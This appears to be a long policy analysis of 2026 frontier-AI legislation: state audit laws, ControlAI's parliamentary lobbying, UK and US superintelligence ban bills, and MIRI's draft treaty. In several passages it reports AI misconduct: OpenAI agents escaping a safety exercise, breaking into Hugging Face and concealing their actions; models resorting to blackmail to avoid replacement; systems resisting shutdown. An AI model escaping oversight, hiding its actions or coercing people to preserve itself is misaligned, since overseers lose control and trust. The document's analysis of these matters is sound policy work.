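An auditor's independence also depends on whether it can pay for its own computing power. METR, a non-profit that began as ARC Evals, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of computing credits for the inquiry, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. METR ran the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The sum is a serious expense for a non-profit that wants to avoid relying on the companies it examines, but it would be less than a tenth of a per cent of revenue for the smallest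 company that Illinois requires to have an audit.

The state would also have to pay. California's agency estimated that an earlier version of Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1405, would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025). The bill charges auditors a registration fee to help cover this, but if few register, taxpayers will probably pay most of it.

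### Three laws instead of one

Companies have long complained that separate state laws would become a patchwork of conflicting rules. Levi and colleagues also call the three frontier laws a patchwork. A developer that works nationwide has to meet three sets of deadlines and deal with different officials.

The laws conflict less than the complaint suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine consider them similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because the main developers operate in all three states. A company can meet the different deadlines for most incidents by reporting to every state within 72 hours. The yearly audit in Illinois is an extra cost, but it doesn't contradict the other two laws. The risk of conflict is greater if more states pass their own laws. Virginia has already ordered a study of IVOs, and two states could one day demand different tests of the same model.

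Legislators also prepared for a federal law. California can accept federal rules on reporting incidents in place of its own, if they are at least as strict. The Illinois Act extends this to rules on audits and on reducing catastrophic risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in the House of Representatives that could replace the state laws. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check whether they obeyed the law and whether their safety measures were adequate. This is more than any state requires, but the bill is still a draft, and the Trump administration has tried to override state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement.

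## How does a campaign group get from a first meeting to a draft law?

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, wants governments to ban superintelligence. This goes further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which let companies build any model as long as they publish and follow their safety policies. ControlAI had no connections in Parliament when it began contacting British parliamentarians in autumn 2024. Two years later, an MP introduced a bill that the group had written.

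ControlAI's staff have described this campaign in more detail than most lobbyists would, so readers can follow it from beginning to end. Nearly all the figures come from the group itself or from people who work with it.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff write policies to stop the development of superintelligence and restrict the technologies that could lead to it. They then try to reach everyone involved in the decision, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

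ControlAI began by spreading awareness because its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), thinks governments will not spend the money and diplomatic effort needed to prevent superintelligence until their leaders believe in the danger. Once enough leaders take it as seriously as nuclear war, he expects their countries to pass national bans and negotiate an international one, which they could enforce with inspections and sanctions.

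With parliamentarians, the staff follow what they call a funnel, a term from sales for a process in which some people drop out at every stage:

1. They write to parliamentarians of all parties, most of whom have never heard of ControlAI, and ask for a meeting.
2. Usually two of them give a briefing on superintelligence and the risk of human extinction.
3. They ask the parliamentarian to sign a short statement.
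4. They encourage the people who sign to speak publicly, for example in a debate or a newspaper article.
5. They help those who want to do more to question ministers, hold a debate, or propose an amendment or a bill.

The statement calls for less than ControlAI wants. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to deliver "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government. The statement does not mention a ban, which ControlAI's staff raised later, once parliamentarians knew the subject better. More than 70 MPs and peers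 have since supported a ban, fewer than signed the statement at Westminster.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads the British work, recalls that the MPs and staff who saw an early version all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word because the experts had used it and because she thought a few early reactions were too little evidence to justify dropping the central message. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

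### What parliamentarians ask

García Martínez found that the parties mostly didn't differ, despite expecting them to. Party mattered less than whether a parliamentarian had a background in computer science, had worked on a problem that countries must solve together, such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. Most parliamentarians had only two to five staff and no time to find or read research papers.

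They were particularly surprised that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer has programmed it to do so. People who are used to ordinary software tend to assume that someone wrote the faulty instruction and can delete it. If that were true of AI, a law could forbid companies to write such instructions. Instead, the law has to deal with behaviour that the developer neither chose nor knows how to prevent.

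García Martínez also quotes an American campaigner, writing as Mass_Driver, who found similar gaps in knowledge in Washington. One member of Congress did not know that people can't readily interpret what happens inside a language model. People in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

Once parliamentarians accept that there is a problem, they want to know what they can do about it. One stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing and complained, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible next steps much earlier. The statement gives a backbencher something to do immediately and gives ControlAI a reason to come back with a larger request.

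Most of her other advice is about trust. She recommends that campaigners give every party the same account, admit what they don't know, and accept the offer of a coffee even when the queue is long. She also advises them to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal they could give up. For instance, someone who wants a price on carbon emissions may prefer a tax to tradable permits but should probably accept either.

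A briefing from ControlAI is still one side of an argument, and parliamentarians hear it from people who have already settled on a ban.

### Where the signatures came from

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on their draft.

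They put the conversion rate at about 48.5 per cent, meaning that almost half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate can't account for all the signatures:

160 meetings × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures

At least 47 of the 125 signatures must therefore have come some other way. The true number is probably higher, because some meetings were follow-ups and others involved only a parliamentarian's staff. According to García Martínez's figures, she had given 126 first briefings to parliamentarians in person up to February 2026. At the same rate, those would have produced about 61 signatures, but the total had already passed 100. On either calculation, around two-fifths of the signatures did not follow directly from a briefing.

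Some parliamentarians signed by email, and others agreed in person before their meeting started. Only a few of them signed because of emails from constituents. ControlAI's British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

That leaves around 40 signatures, most of which probably came through colleagues. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because each had to take a position almost nobody else in Parliament had taken. The next 30 or 40 signed at a steady rate as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs were more willing to join a list that included people they trusted. The briefings may therefore have led indirectly to many of the remaining signatures.

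The conversion rate is also a poor guide to how parliamentarians who have not met ControlAI would respond. The British Parliament and the three devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members. Those who agreed to meet an unknown group about human extinction were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the email, so ControlAI should not expect to persuade half of the rest.

García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Public statements and debates did multiply that winter. In January the House of Lords held two debates that dealt with superintelligence, one of them on an international moratorium. Signing did not speed up in the same way. Miotti reported more than 110 signatures for the period ending in January, so ControlAI gained at most about five a month between then and early May, compared with an average of seven or eight a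 month since December 2024. In late July *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. The most receptive parliamentarians may already have signed, or ControlAI's staff may have been spending their time on the ban.

Not all supporters of the statement share ControlAI's aims. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign there, and a government could meet her goals without banning anything. She told Ahmed that success would mean guardrails, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities.

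Most of the people ControlAI has persuaded do not decide government policy either. Its supporters include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and its staff have briefed the prime minister's office. But in official disclosures covering October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author found about one ministerial meeting on AI with ControlAI and at least 530 with AI companies and their allies. They note that the two figures are not directly comparable, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers. The gap still helps explain why so many signatures have had little effect on the law, since British ministers control most of Parliament's time.

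### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has since tried the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one employee had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months by May 2026. In March, Miotti said the group had met more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined, with one employee in each country, and that this total had roughly doubled in two months. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by then.

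The Canadian Parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Miotti says resulted from ControlAI's work. The witness list lends his claim some support. It included Miotti and a colleague; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence.

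ControlAI's American campaign reaches more assistants than politicians. By May 2026 the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had met 18 members of Congress and briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six. Members of Congress have larger staffs than British MPs and rely on them more, so an assistant's opinion can matter a great deal, but an assistant can't sign a statement on the member's behalf. ControlAI also relies more on mass messaging in America than in Britain. Its supporters sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers up to January 2026, and probably only about 10,000 of them went to British lawmakers. According to its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI plans to expand its American work significantly and to open in the remaining G7 countries.

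### An amendment for emergencies

ControlAI's first legal text was an amendment to a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A group of MPs proposed it on 18 March 2026 as new clause 12, or NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with ControlAI's advice. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

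An amendment to a government bill has a better chance of becoming law than a backbencher's own bill, because the government normally makes sure its bill passes. But an amendment has to fit the bill's subject, and a general ban on superintelligence would not have fitted a bill about the security of computer networks. NC12 instead proposed giving the Secretary of State a last-resort power to order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an "AI security or operational emergency". This meant a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

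The clause also required the Secretary of State to report on what might cause such an emergency and to consider the development of superintelligence as one possible cause. This part would have required very little of the government, but it mattered to ControlAI because it would have put superintelligence into British law as a threat to national security, described as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

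Even if it had passed, the shutdown power would have let a British minister switch off a data centre in Slough but not one in Virginia, where a copy of the same model might be running. It would also have depended on someone noticing the emergency in time. Ahmed noted that when one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, it was reportedly outside the test area for a week before the company realised.

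In early May the Commons had not yet considered NC12, and ministers have since rejected a legal kill switch. They did promise in October to include loss of control in the reporting of AI incidents, so the government has accepted part of the campaigners' description of the problem, but not the power they proposed to deal with it.

In July, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives introduced a more detailed version of the same idea, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let officials first restrict what a model can do or who can use it, then suspend it, and finally order a complete shutdown. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the evidence, including the model's weights. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists ControlAI among the groups that support the bill. When ControlAI's campaign began, Lieu was the only serving legislator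 in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

ControlAI also wrote a complete bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and gives the bill three purposes: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to have Britain begin leading negotiations for an international agreement. On its page about its British work, ControlAI invited any parliamentarian who wanted to introduce the bill to get in touch.

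Sobel introduced the draft in September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He told the Commons that nobody knew how to keep superintelligence under human control, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also said Britain had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. His speech recast the argument about extinction as one about sovereignty, which is easier to make to MPs who find extinction far-fetched.

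In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released the text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would restrict the AI systems companies are already building much more than Sobel's would.

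| | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Britain) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can evade or overpower human authorities | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Precursors | Monitoring and restrictions | Rules on AI that helps design weapons of mass destruction, deceives people or modifies itself |
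| Other advanced AI | No general pause among its stated aims | An immediate pause at 10^25 operations, then a system of federal approval |
| New agency | None among its stated aims | A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a scientific advisory board |
| Penalties | Large fines or prison | Up to 20 years in prison; companies can be dissolved |
| Abroad | The government must seek a global ban | The government must seek international agreements, and use policies such as export controls |

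The British entries rely on Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and on ControlAI's own summary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, likens the American penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. It says companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

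The American pause would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would begin at once for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. These requirements go further than the licensing plan Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated in 2023, and the pause's threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and the state laws.

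Tying the end of the pause to the department's staffing would give a president a good deal of power over the pause. The president could keep it in force for years by leaving posts empty, or speed up AI development by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

Accounts of the precursor rules differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to give people "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes one of these characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign for the department to watch. Existing models can already deceive people, so a ban on that capacity could remove most chatbots from the market, while treating it as a warning sign might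 only lead to an inspection.

### Who wrote the American bill?

ControlAI claims the British bill as its own work, but there is no such evidence for the American one. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not name a campaign group as the bill's author, and members of Congress do not have to disclose who helped them write a bill.

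Some evidence suggests that ControlAI was involved. The group said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, as Pinsent Masons reported, and its staff had visited more than 90 congressional offices. Both bills also combine a ban on superintelligence, restrictions on its precursors and a duty to negotiate abroad. But almost anyone who wanted a worldwide ban would think of this combination, and the bills' definitions have little in common.

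The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain abilities. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses almost exactly the same phrase in its definition of artificial superintelligence, so the drafters probably started from that bill. A campaign group could have pointed them to it or written other parts of the text, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any group did.

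### What would the bans cover?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. The September summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. In the bill, the AI must exceed human performance in most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, even if it doesn't meet the performance threshold.

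For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's petition against superintelligence describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The definitions give different results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of Sanders's announcement, but the same result for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

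| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| American summary, 3 September | Probably banned | Not banned |
| American bill, 23 September | Open to dispute | Not banned |
| British bill | Probably not banned | Not banned |
| Future of Life Institute | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If it did, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks, and a ban using the first American definition would have applied to it from the day it appeared.

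The later definition is harder to apply, because the result depends on which people Astra is compared with and how human thought is divided into domains. Astra would outperform an average adult in most written examinations, but it is much less clear that it would outperform the leading specialists in most fields. It would also score higher if the domains were mathematics, programming and law than if they also included raising a child, running a company and calming an angry crowd. A company's directors could face 20 years in prison depending on these choices, so the department or the courts would have to make them explicit. The other American test is easier to apply, since nobody has shown that Astra could destroy or disempower humanity.

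The criterion in Sobel's bill is whether a system could seriously damage British security because it is able "to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill avoids comparisons with human intelligence. The closest test so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing. They certainly circumvented the people in charge of them, but whether that would count depends on who the "relevant human authorities" are. If they include a company's security staff, the attack is evidence of the ability that the bill describes, although it did not seriously damage British security. If they are only public bodies such as the police and the army, the attack is much weaker evidence.

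The British definition might also cover a specialised hacking program that could disable the police and military networks and do nothing else, though nobody would call that program superintelligent. This makes the bill's title misleading, but covering such a program is not necessarily a fault. If the purpose is to keep people in control, a system's power to remove that control matters more than how many things it can do.

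AlphaFold falls well outside all four definitions. It is far better than any person at one task, but it can't make plans or evade anybody, and training it took much less than 10^25 operations. Only the American precursor rules might affect it. Accurate predictions of protein shapes could give some help to someone designing a toxin, and a strict reading of "uplift" might include any help. The sponsors clearly don't intend this, as Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI. The department would need to set a minimum level of uplift, perhaps by asking how much a system adds to what existing tools allow, as California's SB 53 does for catastrophic risk.

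Another problem with a definition based on ability is that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, which is what first led researchers to thresholds based on compute. A company could break a ban on developing superintelligence and not realise it until the dangerous system already existed. The Future of Life Institute's strict definition is the least likely to ban a useful product, but it would also be the last to apply. The precursor rules and the 10^25 threshold would therefore probably have more effect in practice than either bill's definition of superintelligence.

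### Objections and prospects

Opponents of a national ban usually argue that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, America will lose its lead and the dangerous system will still get built. Some people in the industry told Casar that they would not accept a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that even Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The comparison supports negotiating, but it doesn't support stopping first, since America kept its missiles until the treaty was signed. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can find out what the chips in a data centre are calculating.

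Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable agreement between America and China, so he did not oppose all limits. Other critics, whom Axios does not name, see warnings of an apocalypse as advertising for AI companies and want legislators to deal with the harm AI does now.

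Several employees of those companies sided with the sponsors, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thought a ban would be good for the foreseeable future. In a statement from Sen. Sanders's office, Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". He also dismissed voluntary promises as an alternative, saying that no other industry was allowed to rely on them.

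Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Private members' bills rarely become law in Britain, and the government has refused to support a ban. In America the sponsors faced a Republican Congress and President Trump, who told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won both houses in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even then, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

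The bill may be more useful to its sponsors as a statement of what they want than as a law. When a senior Meta executive later warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban and said that Congress could not wait until 2027, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. If an accident or a change of government makes a ban politically possible, legislators in both countries will have a text ready. Under John Kingdon's theory, they would then use that text, including any remaining weaknesses in its definitions.

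## How do campaign groups and think tanks use each other, and where do they disagree?

Campaign groups rely on think tanks for research that most of them cannot do themselves, and think tanks need campaign groups to demand the policies they design. Their staff often know each other, sign the same letters and worry about the same dangers. They disagree about what is holding governments back, and therefore about whether to hire more people to write papers or to meet legislators.

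### What each side can offer

In 2025, governments drafting policy and AI companies drafting their own safety rules increasingly asked GovAI's researchers for advice. GovAI can estimate how many models a compute threshold will cover in 2028. But as a charity it can do only limited lobbying, and it has no large base of supporters who could write to their representatives.

A campaign group can name the law it wants and ask legislators to vote for it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, found that congressional offices wanted to know which part of the public CAIP represented. In February 2025, CAIP brought teams from 14 university AI safety groups to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI to congressional staff. Offices also asked what other groups thought of CAIP's proposals, so its staff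 kept in touch with industry, academics and copyright owners.

Without campaigners, a technical proposal can reach Congress and attract almost no support. Jeff Alstott of RAND told senators in 2023 that sellers of synthetic DNA should check their customers. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill, would have provided $5 million to develop ways of doing this. According to Green-Lowe, its sponsors could list only one outside endorser, CAIP. He thought the lack of endorsements signaled to Congress that experts did not consider the risk important.

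Campaigners depend on researchers just as much. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that many people should move from research to advocacy. Yet he uses one research paper in all his presentations to policymakers. It describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI models worked as assistants at a fictional company, and some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

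### How they work together

The simplest form of cooperation is a briefing or a social event. CAIP held evenings where AI researchers, congressional staff and other policy people could meet, and invited experts to speak on panels about AI and education, music or national security. AI Safety Connect organises events alongside the international AI summits. At one of these events, officials heard Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.999 per cent. Segerie recommends such events to organisations that believe in the danger but don't want to describe it in their own name.

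Campaign groups also pay for research. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, an older research organisation, to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity and other global risks. The institute gained studies from an organisation that officials already knew, but sceptical readers may trust those studies less because a campaign group paid for them.

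Joint letters let small organisations benefit from each other's reputations. In September 2025 CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 200 of the 1,534 submissions to a later United Nations consultation on AI also called for red lines. But joint letters tend to be vague because every signatory has to accept the wording. Segerie now regrets that the organisers removed a detailed explanation of the risks from the campaign's questions and answers.

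Campaigners have often put researchers' proposals into bills. The sponsors of California's SB 1047 used the threshold of 10^26 operations from *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Fathom's SB 813 adapted Clark and Hadfield's plan for licensed private regulators. CAIP's model bill, first published in April 2024, combined several such ideas. Private auditors would have examined the most advanced models, and a small government office could have blocked a release if it found the audit inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report it, so that officials could see who was accumulating them. Groups of people who lost at least $1 billion in an AI disaster could have sued. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to rely more on auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republican support.

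Groups can also divide the work without a formal agreement. Green-Lowe left most lobbying for voluntary standards and public computing to Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, because they were already known for it. CAIP concentrated on compulsory rules, which few other groups in Washington would openly demand.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has gone further and built its own policy research team. MIRI spent most of its history on the technical problem of making AI safe, then turned to warning the public. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which has four main parts:

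- **Training:** Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Inspectors would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24.
- **Chips:** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.
- **Research:** Countries would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.
- **Enforcement:** An international technical body would check compliance and could revise the limits as methods improved.

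The training limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Meta reported using about 38 times as much computation as the limit allows to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones with that much computation.

The chip limit makes it hard to break the training limit in secret. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the limit in:

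10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

That assumes the chips run continuously at full speed. A better training method could produce a dangerous model with fewer operations, so the treaty also restricts research.

The treaty addresses a common complaint that campaigners demand a ban without explaining how anyone would enforce it. It avoids having to define superintelligence by limiting things that inspectors can count. It would also require intrusive controls on ordinary computing and scientific work, and inspectors would have to find chips that companies or governments had hidden. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

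### Are workable policies ready to use?

Green-Lowe's 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that researchers have largely finished the groundwork and should now help to win votes. One post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, proposes that, at a minimum, developers should have to consult someone else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. Company heads gain much of the profit from an early release but bear only a small part of any harm to the public. Green-Lowe thinks almost any requirement for a second opinion would improve on this.

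Segerie makes a similar argument based on what companies already do. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59 per cent. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, as saying that "a list of 40 things", none of which seem very hard, could remove much of the problem.

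SaferAI's scores show that companies could do much better with known methods, but that even the best existing practices combined would fall far short of full marks. One reader of the essay doubted that these practices were good enough, and another pointed out that today's tests may not work on systems that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that he did not claim to know how to make superintelligence safe. He wanted governments to require tests and incident reports partly because these would reveal when current methods had stopped working.

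Supporters of more research have long worried about choosing the wrong policy. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2021 that experts disagreed even on whether to speed AI up or slow it down. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thinks this is still too cautious, because people can be sure that some regulation is better than none without knowing exactly when superintelligence will arrive.

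Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worked on AI in the Trump White House, makes a different objection. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that an early law would lock in a bad approach and give too much power to an incompetent government. He dismissed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence as too vague to turn into policy. That complaint has some force against Sanders and Casar's bill, whose definitions are disputed, but much less against Green-Lowe's audits or the DNA bill, which set out specific actions. Segerie thinks his real disagreement with Ball is about the odds of catastrophe, because a one-in-two chance would justify a clumsy law and a very small chance would not.

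### Is political will what is missing?

Based on impressions from his own meetings, Segerie estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

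To show that political will matters, Segerie used estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if governments and companies continued much as they were, and at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, which lowered the share of the risk that the agreement would remove from about 84 per cent to about 58 per cent. These figures are one person's judgement, but the discussion of them exposed the central disagreement. Greenblatt said much would depend on how well governments carried out the agreement, and Segerie replied that this, too, depended largely on political will.

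However, political support is not enough when the technical methods needed to enforce a policy don't exist. Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) that in many cases "the barriers and uncertainties faced are at least partly technical". Even with the full support of the US and Chinese governments, inspectors would still need a way to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted use of the same chips. The Illinois law has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it requires auditors to follow professional standards that hardly exist. GovAI adds that decision-makers often "lack a full picture of the policy options available to them" and of the trade-offs.

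The Illinois case also supports the campaigners, because some technical questions get answered only after a law creates demand for answers. Research is more necessary where a mistake would be hard to reverse or where, as in an arms treaty, neither side will sign without reliable inspections.

Some researchers would rather prepare plans and wait for a crisis to create the political will to act on them. Segerie doubts that officials will recognise the crisis. When Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, he found that ministers' advisers became more interested in cyberattacks but not in loss of control, and some asked whether it was all hype. John Kingdon's theory supports both sides, because taking advantage of a policy window requires both a finished proposal and an advocate whom officials already trust.

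The campaigners' best-known statistic is Green-Lowe's estimate that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates in 2025, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He counted job titles, mostly from organisations' websites, and left out his own staff of ten. Including them would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. Segerie would prefer one to one, or even three advocates for each researcher. Advocates are scarce by this count, but it doesn't measure how much another advocate would achieve. Forty members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. This happened while researchers greatly outnumbered advocates, though advances in AI may explain most of the growth.

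### Should think tanks say "extinction"?

Segerie's most serious charge is that think tanks hide what they believe. He says that of the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him, nearly all are less clear about it in public. In one case, about ten organisations, most of which had signed the call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risks, not even cyberattacks, because the organisers feared that an official who doubted one of them would stop reading. Segerie hesitated for two weeks before CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission, which named specific risks.

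He also had his staff search the 1,534 submissions to the UN consultation. The word "takeover" appeared in one, "superintelligence" in 15 and "cyber" in 518. A reader then used an AI model to search for ideas instead of words, and found that 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, discussed loss of control or something similar. Segerie answered that only around nine of the submissions he reread were really about extinction or human disempowerment. Neither count can show that anyone hid an opinion, since most of the organisations may have been more worried about other things. The joint submission is better evidence of self-censorship, though it is a single case and Segerie does not name the groups.

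The argument for this caution is that officials invite people they trust. Segerie sees the merit of this argument, because CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly by looking like a serious institution. He had removed the page on risks from CeSIA's website, and later called this a mistake. When a reader urged him to restore it at once, he said it was not a priority because the site was mostly there "to open doors".

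CAIP was frank about catastrophic risks, but it didn't ask for a ban. Green-Lowe found that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research usually led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing compulsory audits got him invited back. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI had more success in London, where more than 100 parliamentarians signed a statement containing the word "extinction". The two accounts are compatible, because her statement asked for regulation that Labour had already promised, whereas Green-Lowe met resistance when he raised an extreme remedy. On this evidence, a think tank can probably name the danger without losing its audience if its request sounds achievable.

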